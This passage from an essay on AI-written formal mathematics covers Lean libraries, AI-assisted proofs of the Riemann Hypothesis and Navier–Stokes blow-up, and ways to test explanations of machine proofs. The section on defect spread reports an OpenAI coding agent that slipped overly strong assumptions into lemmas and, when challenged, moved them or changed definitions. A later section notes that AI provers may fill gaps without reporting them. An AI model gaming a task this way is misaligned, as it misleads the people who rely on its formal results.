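- `Polynomial.cyclotomic_prime` says that for a prime *p*, the sum 1 + *x* + … + *x*ᵖ⁻¹ is the *p*th "cyclotomic polynomial".
- `Polynomial.cyclotomic.irreducible` says that every cyclotomic polynomial is irreducible.

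Together they turn the quotient into a sum, identify the sum and finish the proof. The hard part is finding them, because they are in three different files and the word "cyclotomic" doesn't appear in the problem.

Gao and colleagues had a language model write a plain-language description of each item in Mathlib. The model started with the most basic items, so that each description could draw on earlier ones. To help a prover, another model sketches a proof in ordinary language and writes a search query for each step. The system compares these queries with the descriptions and discards results that don't help. If Mathlib lacks the results the sketch needs, the model revises the sketch and searches again.

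Gao and colleagues tested their search tool on 100 graduate-level algebra problems. With the same limit on attempts each time, the prover, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 4 problems without a search tool, 16 with the best rival tool and 20 with theirs. But in a separate test on 69 theorems, the top ten search results covered only 46 per cent of the lemmas that the proofs needed, counting interchangeable lemmas as one. They also acknowledge that a stronger agent can compensate for a poor search tool by rewording its queries or proving the missing lemmas itself.

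### Whether explanation is only a human need

The descriptions in that system are short explanations that one AI model writes for others to use. *CircuitProver* (2026) extends the idea in a system for verifying computer hardware. The system keeps two libraries. One contains checked theorems, with details specific to their original circuits removed. The other contains notes on how a proof breaks up its problem, why it uses particular lemmas and when to reuse them.

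For example, a circuit that adds two numbers digit by digit passes a carry from each step to the next, as people do on paper. The notes contain instructions for the prover to identify the sequence of carries and apply a stored theorem about the whole sequence, instead of working through the digits one at a time. This is close to what Avigad means by understanding, because the notes help the prover adapt an old proof to a new problem.

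Provers can also learn from the proofs themselves. Ye and colleagues built a library of 5,546 checked proofs that a model had written, then gave the same model 744 new competition-style theorems. With one attempt at each, it solved 49.5 per cent unaided and 53.4 per cent when its prompt included the eight most relevant proofs from the library. Eight random proofs made almost no difference (49.6 per cent). The model used the proofs as worked examples. For theorems it solved only with their help, 92 per cent of its proofs did not copy any library proof word for word. A checked proof therefore contains more for a model than DeMillo and Lipton's single bit, although the gain of four percentage points is modest.

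In another test, Ye and colleagues used artificial theorems, each built from earlier ones. Their system proved 19.8 per cent of them when it could keep its library from one theorem to the next, and 7.3 per cent when the library was emptied each time. The test was designed to reward reuse, so it shows that reuse can help, but not how often reuse is possible in real mathematics.

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examined LEGO-Prover, an earlier system that stored lemmas as it worked, and found no evidence that the system's successful proofs directly reused any of them. The lemmas were too specific to the problems they came from. The system in *DreamProver* (2026) tries to avoid this by generalising its lemmas, merging similar ones and deleting others.

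#### Why speed is not enough

In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) offer a general reason why good definitions would help any reader. They argue that human mathematics differs from the mass of all valid deductions because people can compress it by building definitions on other definitions. Numerals similarly shorten a million tally marks to seven digits. In Mathlib, the length of an item stays about the same however many layers of definitions are beneath it, but it grows exponentially with the number of layers if you replace every reference with what it stands for.

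If each layer of definitions doubles the expanded length, a machine a billion times faster than a person could get only about 30 layers further if neither used the definitions, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) therefore concludes that even agents a billion times faster than people will have to keep to mathematics that compresses well.

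Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, also treat both people and proof checkers as readers with limited resources. They worry that AI proofs may resist compression, leaving mathematics "useful to machines" but incomprehensible to people. They cite results in logic showing that some true statements have long proofs that can't be shortened much within a given system. But the shortened Riemann proof shows that an enormous AI proof can be replaced by a far shorter one.

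#### How much disorder machines can tolerate

AI systems have already achieved a lot with code that human reviewers would reject. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared four libraries that AI systems wrote with little human review against three human-reviewed libraries, including Mathlib. It counted the facts proved inside a longer proof, where no other theorem can cite them. The AI-written libraries had 0.81 to 3.22 of these per theorem, while the human-reviewed ones had 0.21 to 0.64. The AI systems also marked 14 to 37 per cent of their definitions and theorems as private, so that other files couldn't use them, compared with 1 to 4 per cent in the human-reviewed libraries.

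Part of the difference may come from what the libraries are for. Mathlib's community keeps a separate archive of one-off proofs, which has 0.89 of these inner facts per theorem, within the AI range. But only 3.3 per cent of the archive is private, so purpose doesn't explain the difference in the private share.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures how much authors shorten their proofs by proving repeated steps only once. Mathlib achieves 73 per cent of the possible reduction, and human research code 61 per cent. OpenAI's proofs achieve a smaller share than Mathlib's, even though they contain more repetition.

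In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) asked other Lean users in February how a library that AI systems wrote and maintained would collapse, "if it collapses at all". Joseph Myers replied that the waste would multiply. If each proof is ten times too long and each theorem uses ten times too many lemmas, the result is a hundred times too long, and with *n* such levels it is 10ⁿ times too long. The first Riemann proof was about 230 times as long as the version released five days later, which is between two and three levels of waste by Myers's reckoning. Claude could evidently cope with that much waste, but three more levels would multiply it by a thousand.

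In the same discussion, Shreyas Srinivas raised a different worry, that models might improve more slowly once messy AI-written code outweighed Mathlib in their training data. One AI-written library in Asher and Pellegrino's study already has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times the size of Mathlib. That size makes the worry realistic, but it doesn't show that training on such code does harm.

The evidence so far suggests that provers need organisation too, though much less than people do. They may also work better with different kinds of organisation. A prover might work well with 50 oddly named lemmas that a student could not remember.

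### A community of provers

Ted Chiang's short story "The Evolution of Human Science", first published in *Nature* in 2000, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal. In it, enhanced humans are so far ahead that ordinary scientists no longer do original research and instead try to interpret the enhanced humans' discoveries.

A mathematical version might replace the enhanced humans with AI provers. They would start with Mathlib, exchange only checked Lean code without prose or comments, and receive no outside instructions. They could go on proving theorems indefinitely, and they wouldn't have to trust each other, because each could check whatever it received.

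They can also improve what they have. One prover might prove the two-squares identity from the previous section, and others the versions for *a*² + 2*b*² and *a*² + 3*b*². Another could then replace them all with a single theorem:

(*a*² + *nb*²)(*c*² + *nd*²) = (*ac* − *nbd*)² + *n*(*ad* + *bc*)²

The library gets shorter and now covers every *n*, so the provers can recognise the change as an improvement without any human judgement.

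The provers would have a harder time identifying which questions matter. Aksenov and colleagues suggest measuring a theorem's interest by how much it compresses and by its position in the network of references, using a method like Google's for ranking web pages. This would give the provers something to aim for, but the ranking would depend on what was already in the library, so it wouldn't reflect a physicist's need for a particular result. The philosopher Yehuda Rav, whom Enayat discusses, imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could settle any properly formulated problem. A person would still have to choose which problems to give it.

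The provers would also have trouble inferring what people mean by a definition. A preference for short theorems sometimes leads to the usual meaning. Excluding 1 from the primes, for example, avoids an exception to the theorem that each number has only one prime factorisation, since 6 would otherwise be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. But the same preference favours setting 1/0 to 0, because many theorems about division then need fewer conditions. The provers could not infer from the code that people accept excluding 1 as part of the real meaning of "prime" but setting 1/0 to 0 only as a convenience.

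Connecting a definition to the physical world is even harder. The same equation can describe both heat spreading through metal and dye spreading through still water. If a prover invents a name for the equation's solutions, its proofs don't show whether those solutions describe heat, dye or nothing physical.

Real language models have an advantage here, because training on human writing has given them a good idea of what people mean by "prime" and "heat". But a new model trained only on the community's code wouldn't have that knowledge.

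#### Tau Ceti

The closest real project is Tau Ceti, the 6.5-million-line library. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative are developing it with academic and industry partners. AI systems write all the mathematical code and review each other's contributions. People supply what the imaginary community lacks by deciding which areas of mathematics to cover and writing the rules that the AI reviewers follow.

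The project's description calls AI-formalised definitions "a priori, untrustworthy". Its organisers hope to establish trust in them by proving further theorems about them and connecting them to other parts of mathematics. They leave clarity and understanding to human-curated libraries such as Mathlib.

This caution seems justified. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, studied a largely AI-written formalisation of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry. The code compiled without a `sorry`, but an expert review found serious problems with its definitions, the generality of its theorems and how others would have to use it. AI agents revising the code responded well to local criticisms that a program could check, but were still weak at choosing definitions.

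Tau Ceti shows that AI systems can maintain a very large library without an early collapse, at least while people direct them. But the library is still young, depends on Mathlib and follows Mathlib's design decisions, so it doesn't show what would happen if provers worked for years without human direction.

### How far a defect spreads

The "Single Point of Collapse" that DeMillo and Lipton warn of becomes more dangerous as a library grows. If every theorem supports three new ones, a false lemma has 59,049 (3¹⁰) dependent theorems ten levels above it.

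Anything can be proved from a contradiction, but a false lemma undermines only the proofs that depend on it. Lean's proof expressions name the theorems they cite, so a program can list every theorem whose proof relies on the lemma. Many of those theorems may still be true and have other proofs.

A proof of `False` in the library would be more dangerous when AI provers will use any result that passes the checker. They could use it to prove any goal, and could soon be citing it everywhere. That would also make the fault easier to notice, because they could then prove both a conjecture and its negation.

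Once programmers have fixed a soundness bug, anyone can run the corrected checker over the whole library. It will reject the false lemma and then every theorem that cites it, and the provers can look for new proofs. The collapse that DeMillo and Lipton fear could therefore be repaired, although people might have acted on false results before anyone found the bug.

Tau Ceti already has a similar routine for ordinary updates. Every hour, a program checks for a newer version of Mathlib. AI workers repair whatever the new version breaks, and the result must pass a full set of automated tests, an audit of its axioms and a review.

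Rechecking proofs won't reveal an unfaithful definition, because the proofs that use it are valid. Suppose a library counts 1 as a prime. A prover can then show that every positive whole number has a prime factor by choosing 1 each time, and every checker will accept the proof. This proof fails once the definition is corrected. But the theorem that there are infinitely many primes is true under either definition, and its proof may pass before and after the correction. The list of failed proofs therefore isn't enough to show which results the mistake affected.

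Proving more theorems can reveal a bad definition, as Tau Ceti's organisers hope, but only if the provers don't adjust the definition or the theorem to avoid the problem. In the discussion that Buzzard started, Srinivas described asking an OpenAI coding agent to formalise a well-known theorem about computer networks. The agent added unreasonably strong assumptions to important lemmas. When he objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions. He was using GPT-5.2, and newer models may do better, but AI reviewers must still look for this behaviour under Tau Ceti's rules, where it is called "pushing around the lump in the carpet".

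## Turning machine proofs into explanations people can follow

AI provers can work with messy code, but people who want to know why a theorem holds usually need somebody to reorganise the proof first. How well that can work depends on whether the proof is one that nobody has explained well or one that is too complex for anyone to read in a lifetime, a distinction Litt drew in the HeadTopics interviews.

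A mathematician who studies five pages a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years will get through 50,000 pages. If the clearest possible account of a proof has 250,000 pages, no one person will ever read it all, but she could read an account of 1,000 pages in less than a year. Nobody knows in advance how long the clearest account is. Finding a short one shows that the original was badly explained, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. A computer could in principle try every shorter piece of code, but even if each symbol had only two possible values, there would be more than 10³⁰⁰ candidates with 1,000 symbols.

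Alpöge said on 23 November that his mention of 250,000 pages of prose was a joke, according to a HeadTopics summary of a WIRED article. The figure had made the Riemann proof look hopelessly complex, but it doesn't show how long an explanation has to be. He also said that the code contained a lot of obvious rubbish, though it still compiled, so there was plenty to remove.

### Shortening the formal proof

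An AI prover might include unnecessary steps when proving that the sum of two even numbers is even. Suppose it first records that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, which it never uses, and then treats *a* = 0 as a separate case. A program can remove the unused fact by following references backwards from the last line and deleting whatever it doesn't reach. This method can't remove the separate case, because the proof as written depends on it. To remove that case, someone has to notice that the general argument also covers zero, which amounts to finding a new proof.

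Volunteers ran into this limit when they set up a project called rh-trim to map and shrink the Riemann proof's code. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, deleting everything the final theorems didn't use would have shrunk the code by at most about 8 per cent, and the volunteers never got the reduced version to compile.

Language models can look for new proofs that can't be reached by deleting parts of an existing one. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to shorten Lean proofs without human examples of how to do it. A simple program first removes commands that have no effect. The model then writes many shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the process starts again from the shortest valid version.

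After eight rounds, the system had shortened 194 proofs of mostly school-level competition problems by an average of 87 per cent, and 75 proofs from a harder undergraduate competition by an average of 57 per cent. The longest proofs shrank by a smaller fraction, so the average length in the harder set fell by only 45 per cent, from 1,468 tokens (short pieces of code) to 811. When Gu and colleagues asked another model to repair failed attempts using Lean's error messages, the repaired proofs were often longer than the originals.

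A shorter proof isn't always clearer. Gu and colleagues measure a proof's length in tokens, excluding comments, so the one-word `ring` proof of the two-squares identity would score better than any version that used complex numbers to explain where the identity comes from.

Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic made the largest reduction so far, using Claude to cut the Riemann proof to 76,000 lines. Sernau gave only an outline of his method. He replaced definitions with what they stand for to get one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then organized the result into definitions again. This helps because duplication across files can be hard to see. One file might prove a fact about even numbers and another the same fact about multiples of 2, and the overlap is obvious only once both definitions are written out. Some parts needed new arguments, including one that removed material related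 to Vandiver's conjecture, a claim about number systems built from roots of 1.

Anthropic's team also released a version intended for readers. It has about 300,000 lines, excluding comments and blank lines, and is roughly four times as long as the compact version. Claude wrote the code and documentation for both, with direction and advice from people. The team said that no mathematician had read the proof through.

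Anthropic may not have been far ahead of others. A developer commenting on the release said he had finished about 70 per cent of his own reduction, in 35,000 lines, using one OpenAI agent on a 100-dollar subscription. Nobody appears to have checked this claim. At the same rate, the whole reduction would have run to about 50,000 lines.

### From code to prose

Once the code is a manageable size, people explaining the proof need to know how its parts fit together. A program can draw a map with an arrow from each theorem to the ones that cite it. Theorems with many connections to each other probably belong in the same chapter. If every route to the final theorem passes through one lemma, that lemma is probably a key step in the argument.

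According to ITHome, such an analysis of Alpöge's code showed that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of it. The rest built tools the argument needs, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. A number theorist who already knows those theories can go straight to the final argument. But 6.6 per cent of the original is still more than a million lines, so a map alone doesn't make the proof readable.

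Next, a model describes each group of lemmas in ordinary language, and finally experts rebuild the argument. They decide which steps matter, recognise results they know under other names, and leave out what their readers can supply. Some experts ignore the machine's order. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks an AI system for the new ideas and general plan of an AI-written paper, then fills in the details himself, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. In August, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine tried to read a paper by Claude directly, about a problem related to the Riemann Hypothesis. He gave up after two hours, saying there was something in it but it was too complicated and "not human".

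### From 49 pages to half a page

Experts can sometimes make a machine's argument much shorter. After OpenAI announced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in May, mathematicians wrote their own exposition of it. The best-known example of shortening is the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI's model produced in October.

Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) explains the result by comparing the strip that contains the zeta function's non-trivial zeros to a road with eight equal lanes. The model proved that no zero lies in either outer lane, which means that the real part of every non-trivial zero is between 1/8 and 7/8. Before this, mathematicians could exclude only a border that kept narrowing along the road.

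OpenAI's paper was 49 pages long. Maksym Radziwiłł called the company's papers on the subject horribly written and said any mathematical journal would reject them outright. According to Superinteressante, he said a few weeks later that he had summarised the argument in half a page.

Half a page is about 1/98 the length of the 49-page original, but Radziwiłł was an unusually well-prepared reader. He and Alexander Dunn had developed techniques that contributed to the proof, according to kwnorton (2026) in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*. Jonathan Keating said the proof combined many things people had already toyed with, as Hindustan Times reports in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Half a page could be enough to remind a specialist of known methods and explain how they fit together, but a student new to those methods would need much more, perhaps more than the original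 49 pages.

OpenAI also released a second manuscript, whose exposition people had edited for readability. It gives a weaker bound, 11/12 instead of 7/8. Dunn said he believed the second manuscript was correct. In Litt's terms, the quasi-Riemann proof was badly explained, and the people best able to explain it were those whose ideas it used.

### Deciphering the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof was harder because it came with almost no text. Only one of its more than 175,000 files contained comments. About a hundred people worked on reducing it, according to ITHome, and many others tried to explain it. Siniša Slijepčević, a mathematician in Zagreb, said in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that at least ten accounts of the basic ideas appeared within 24 hours. He thinks they covered only the most superficial 15 to 20 per cent of the proof.

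The hard part, he says, was the "theta tower", the precise construction at the centre of the argument. His team worked through it with its own AI platform, Aleph. Several dozen AI agents sharing one database ran for four days, while mathematicians sent hundreds of prompts to stop them getting lost in the messy code. The team says it produced the first full prose version and found that key steps used results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whom the code doesn't mention. These are claims about the team's own work and software, but the second shows how a prose account can help, because a reader who knows where a step comes from can look up the original paper and learn the method there.

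Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote another guide with help from Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that it explains the basic argument in 15 steps that connect the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large.

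Combining divisibility with a bound on size can show that a number is 0. For example, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰, which is 1,024, is either 0 or at least 1,024 in size, so if it is smaller than that, it must be 0. If the number is divisible by a higher power of 2, a weaker bound on its size is enough. Stepanov's argument for function fields relies on a similar conflict, between a polynomial's repeated zeros and its degree. In the Riemann proof, the conflict between divisibility and size leads to estimates with the exponent one half, which is the square root in Schoenfeld's bound on the error in counting primes.

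Readers can now choose between several versions of the proof:

| Version | Length | State |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's code | 17.4 million lines | Complete and machine-checked |
| Sernau's readable code | About 300,000 lines | Complete and machine-checked |
| Sernau's compact code | About 76,000 lines | Complete and machine-checked |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | A central step depends on 13 unproved hypotheses |
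| Bartosz Naskręcki's exposition | 1,155 pages | Written with substantial AI help, no full human review |
| rh-lean-roadmap's exposition | 1,687 pages | Written with substantial AI help, no full human review |

These lengths are close to what Abhishek Saha, of Queen Mary University of London, expected. He told WIRED that mathematicians working together could shorten the proof to under 10,000 pages, and possibly under 1,000. ITHome's estimate of just under 1,300 pages for the compact version also looks accurate, but only by luck, because ITHome based it on the joke about 250,000 pages.

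Slijepčević says that a professional mathematician could now read and check the whole Riemann proof, though this would probably take several years. Few people, if any, have done so. In early December, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reported James Maynard's view that no human yet fully understood the proof.

*The Reader Number*, an essay by hybridhorizons, proposes counting the living people who could say what a result means, why it is true and what follows from it. Nobody has measured this number for any theorem, but the essay suggests looking for seminar notes, courses and new names for concepts, which people tend to produce only after they have understood something. By that standard, one good lecture course is stronger evidence of understanding than a thousand pages of AI-written prose.

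### How to test an explanation

When Lean verifies a proof, it doesn't verify a prose explanation of that proof. A language model can describe a valid proof fluently and still be wrong about how the proof works. People can make the same mistake. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Alpöge admitted in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense".

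OpenAI's October release gives some evidence about machine-written mathematics that Lean hasn't checked. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the company withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. DeMillo and Lipton had left open which group the withdrawn manuscripts came from when they cited the withdrawals against machine checking. Three is a small number, but it includes only the mistakes found by then. Those manuscripts were also meant to be proofs, and a mistaken explanation of a proved theorem is harder to notice, because the theorem is true and nothing goes wrong when people use it.

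An explanation therefore has to be tested by using the explanation itself. One way is to ask what would happen if the theorem had one fewer condition. If a prime *p* divides *a* × *b* but not *a*, then it divides *b*. Lean can prove this in two lines:

```lean
theorem prime_divides (p a b : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime)
    (h : p ∣ a * b) (ha : ¬ p ∣ a) : p ∣ b := by
  have hc : p.Coprime a := hp.coprime_iff_not_dvd.mpr ha
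  exact hc.dvd_of_dvd_mul_left h
```

The symbol `∣` means "divides" and `¬` means "not". The line beginning `have` shows that *p* and *a* have no common factor except 1. The last line uses this to prove that *p* divides *b*.

The last line works for any number that has no common factor with *a*, prime or not. Suppose a model instead gives the convincing but mistaken explanation that it works because a prime can't be split between *a* and *b*. That implies the last line should fail if you delete the condition `hp`, which requires *p* to be prime. But when you delete it, Lean reports an error in the `have` line and accepts the last one. Without `hp`, *p* could be 6, which divides 4 × 9 but neither 4 nor 9. The last line doesn't apply in that case because 6 and 4 share the factor 2.

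The same test works on long proofs, although deleting one condition may break thousands of lines. The test applies only to an explanation of a particular proof, because another proof of the same theorem may use the condition in a different place.

Another test is to have someone who hasn't seen the original code translate the explanation back into Lean. A missing or false step should hold them up. But if an AI prover does the translation, it may fill the gap without reporting it, or find a different proof. A successful translation is convincing only if each claim in the prose has a matching formal statement. This is close to what DeDeo and Duede mean when they require a formal proof to track an informal one. Rubinstein's draft is useful here because its 13 hypotheses show exactly where it is incomplete. However, the test can't show whether the author is right about which step is the main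 idea, because Lean can't check that.

The most demanding test is to use the idea on another problem. On 29 November the AI company Axiom announced that it had extended Alpöge's method from the Dirichlet L-functions his proof covers to the zeta functions of two families of number systems. According to Root.cz, an independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiled and relied on exactly three external axioms, all of which Axiom had declared. These axioms are theorems from the literature that the code assumes without proof, and someone still has to confirm that it states them correctly.

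If the extension holds up, the method works on other problems. That wouldn't show that anyone's explanation of the method is right, because an AI system might have adapted the code without using an explanation. To test an explanation, researchers could give the same new problem to two similar groups of mathematicians, only one of which had read the explanation.

### The missing "penumbra"

Even an accurate explanation of every step would leave out much of what mathematicians usually learn from each other. Someone who has worked on a theorem for months knows which approaches failed and why. She also knows which steps are essential and which are technical details, and this affects how she writes. Tao calls this surrounding knowledge a "penumbra". In a Lean forum post that Superinteressante describes, he warned that a machine-generated proof can pass every check and still lack it.

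In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao divided mathematical work into generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and making it part of the theory and teaching of the subject. He said that AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't do the other three alone. The work on the Riemann proof mostly supports this claim. AI systems did much of the writing, but Slijepčević's agents needed hundreds of prompts from mathematicians, and people had not yet fully reviewed the long expositions.

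People can recover part of the penumbra by weakening a lemma, removing a condition or trying a simpler construction, then seeing what breaks in Lean. This is much easier with Sernau's compact version, which compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful one.

AI developers could also publish their systems' failed attempts. When OpenAI published ten results in August, it included the model's account of how each idea came about, according to hybridhorizons. Such accounts could supply some of what Tao finds missing. But Lean can't check an explanation of why an approach failed, so readers would have to test it like any other machine-written explanation.

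Failed attempts by people may be just as useful. Slijepčević says several elegant partial proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis each have a gap that nobody has been able to fill. He hopes to fill one of these gaps with an idea buried in Alpöge and Claude's proof. The result could be a shorter proof that mathematicians understand more deeply. They would know why it needs that idea because they had already tried to do without it.

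## Whether science and engineering can rely on unexplained theorems

People who want to use a theorem may not be willing to wait years for mathematicians to understand its proof, and often they don't have to. A carpenter fitting a diagonal brace across a frame 3 metres wide and 4 metres high can use Pythagoras's theorem to get a length of 5 metres, even if she couldn't prove it. But the brace will fit only if four conditions hold:

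- The theorem is true.
- Its hypotheses hold, which here means that the corner is a right angle.
- The mathematical model fits the world, so the beams are close enough to straight lines.
- What people build matches the model, so somebody has really cut the brace to 5 metres.

A machine-checked proof establishes only that a theorem is true as formally stated. If a builder uses Pythagoras's theorem to calculate a 5-metre brace for a corner that is actually 91 degrees instead of 90, the brace will be about 4 centimetres too short, even though the theorem has been proved. Suppose that an application depends on four conditions, one of which is that the theorem is true, and that each has an independent 99 per cent chance of holding. All four then hold about 96 per cent of the time, and making the theorem certain raises this only to 97 per cent.

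### Testing for primes

Encryption software needs large primes, and the generalised Riemann Hypothesis (GRH) offers a way to recognise them. If *n* is prime and doesn't divide *a*, then dividing *a*ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Checking this remainder identifies many composite numbers, but 561 (3 × 11 × 17) can pass the check, because dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 also leaves 1.

Gary Miller's 1976 test therefore also uses the steps on the way to 1. Halving 560 until the result is odd gives 35. Dividing 2³⁵ by 561 leaves a remainder of 263, and squaring repeatedly gives remainders of 166, 67 and 1. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could have squares that leave a remainder of 1. Since 67 is neither, 561 isn't prime.

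The base in this example is 2. A composite number can pass the test for some bases, so we need to know how many to try. Eric Bach proved in 1990 that if GRH is true, every odd composite number *n* fails for at least one base up to 2(ln *n*)². An odd number that passes for every base up to this limit is therefore prime. For a number with 2,048 binary digits (about 617 decimal digits), ln *n* is about 1,420 and the limit is about 4 million. Bach's result needs GRH only for Dirichlet L-functions, and *Гипотеза Римана* confirms that Alpöge's proof covers all of those.

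In practice, programmers use far fewer bases and choose them at random. Michael Rabin showed in 1980, without assuming GRH, that at most a quarter of the possible bases let a composite number pass. The chance that a composite number passes with 40 random bases is therefore at most 4⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion trillion.

That is the chance that a given composite number passes, but a user wants to know the chance that a number which has passed is composite. Only about one in 710 odd numbers of this size is prime, so if the user picks odd numbers at random, the second chance could be about 710 times the first, which is still less than one in a billion trillion.

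If each base takes 0.001 seconds, 40 bases take 0.04 seconds and 4 million take over an hour. People who insist on certainty don't need GRH either. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a method that is always right and, in theory, always reasonably fast. In practice, people who want to prove that a number is prime usually use quicker methods based on elliptic curves.

The GRH test's one real advantage is that it doesn't need random numbers. An attacker who can predict the bases a randomized test will use can construct a composite number that passes for all of them. But fixing the random-number generator is much easier than doing 100,000 times as much work.

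A programmer can safely use GRH here without understanding its proof, because Bach's hypotheses hold exactly. The input is a whole number, not a measurement, and no physical model is involved. The program still has to be correct. But the proof of GRH changes very little, since anyone could already run the test and its answers are the same.

### Equations and real fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations are the opposite case, because engineers rely on them constantly but only as a model. They apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

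∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* − ν∆*u* = *f*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction), and *f* any outside force. The first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves. The next two describe the effects of pressure and friction. Another equation keeps the density constant.

The prize problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. A simpler equation shows how this could happen. Suppose a speed *v* starts at 1 and satisfies d*v*/d*t* − *v*² = *f*, where the outside force *f* is zero. The solution is *v* = 1/(1 − *t*), which is 10 at *t* = 0.9, 100 at *t* = 0.99, and undefined at *t* = 1. At *t* = 0.99, d*v*/d*t* and *v*² are both 10,000, so they cancel and the force is still zero.

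#### What the two results claim

The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth outside force makes the speed of a fluid that starts at rest grow without limit in a finite time, although the fluid's total kinetic energy stays bounded. According to Quanta Magazine, outside forces in such problems can represent gravity or a propeller, and the prize problem requires them to be smooth.

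Any flow satisfies the equations if you define the force as whatever the left-hand side adds up to. It is hard to find a flow that blows up while this force stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a spinning column of fluid that gets narrower as it speeds up. When the time left before blow-up falls to a ten-thousandth of what it was, the column becomes 100 times narrower and slightly more than 100 times faster. Its volume shrinks by a factor of nearly a million, so its energy falls even as its speed rises.

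The column alone would need an infinite force at its edge, so the construction adds rings of small ripples whose motion carries momentum to where it is missing. A tiny outside force starts each ripple, and the ripples appear at finer and finer scales as the blow-up approaches.

The result settles two of the four versions of the Navier–Stokes prize problem, both of which allow an outside force. Lean checked the proof, and outsiders ran it through their own checkers, according to de Moura. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society was still cautious, writing in *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the problem "may finally have been resolved". It also noted that the proof followed a strategy closely related to one from Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

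On 20 November, the day Alpöge released his Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that blow-up can happen with no outside force. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they compute an approximate solution and then prove that an exact one lies close to it. The same idea works for the square root of 2. The square of 1.414 is slightly below 2 and the square of 1.415 is slightly above, so an exact root must lie between 1.414 and 1.415.

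This method depends on the numerical part being right. A few days after the release, Hindustan Times reported that, according to the paper's repository, a numerical certificate the proof depends on had not yet been released, so outsiders couldn't repeat the whole check. The newspaper also reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed the formal statement, but it said the same about the Riemann proof when that was no longer true. The missing certificate is therefore the better reason for caution.

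Tao thinks the general strategy is clear but the paper needs more work to become a properly written proof. Computational Complexity had already noted in September that Lean was becoming a "time-stamp", a way to claim a theorem before explaining it.

#### Why neither result changes a pipe

Suppose a column of water with a radius of one centimetre is spinning at one metre per second, and its speed rises in inverse proportion to its radius. By the time the radius is a thousandth of a millimetre, the water is moving at 10 kilometres per second, about seven times the speed of sound in water. Water compresses noticeably well before it reaches that speed, so the assumption of constant density has failed. The starting figures are invented, but some assumption must fail before the speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) acknowledges that real fluids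 can't move infinitely fast and that blow-up marks a breakdown of the model.

The theorem therefore concerns the limits of the equations. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* points out that water in a pipe won't move any differently because of it, and engineers have built a century of technology on the equations without waiting for an answer. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said in Spektrum's *Millennium-Problem* that blow-up wouldn't make planes suddenly fall from the sky. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* calls the problem "important but useless".

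A proof that blow-up never happens would also have been of limited use. Engineers simulate a flow by dividing space into small cells, and they need to know how small to make them. They can't work that out from a theorem that the exact solution is always smooth, unless it includes numerical limits on how quickly the flow can vary.

Blow-up could also be too delicate to occur in practice. In 2025 Gómez-Serrano, Buckmaster and others worked with Google DeepMind on "unstable singularities", which the smallest disturbance prevents. They wrote in their abstract, quoted on Lean's chat forum, that these probably play a central part in the Navier–Stokes problem. That was before the 2026 results. OpenAI's main theorem establishes that a suitable force exists, but not that a slightly different force would also work, so it leaves open whether the blow-up is too delicate to occur in practice.

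Here an explanation is more useful to an engineer than the theorem. An engineer who has only the Lean code knows that a smooth force can make the model fail, and might reasonably worry about propellers. OpenAI's description of the ripples would settle that worry, because the force has to start them in exactly the right places on ever finer scales, which no propeller could do.

### Fetzer's argument

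Even when a model is excellent, somebody has to build or run something that matches it. This is the subject of an old dispute about proving programs correct. Such proofs are almost as old as the computer. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) dates Alan Turing's proof about a small program to 1948.

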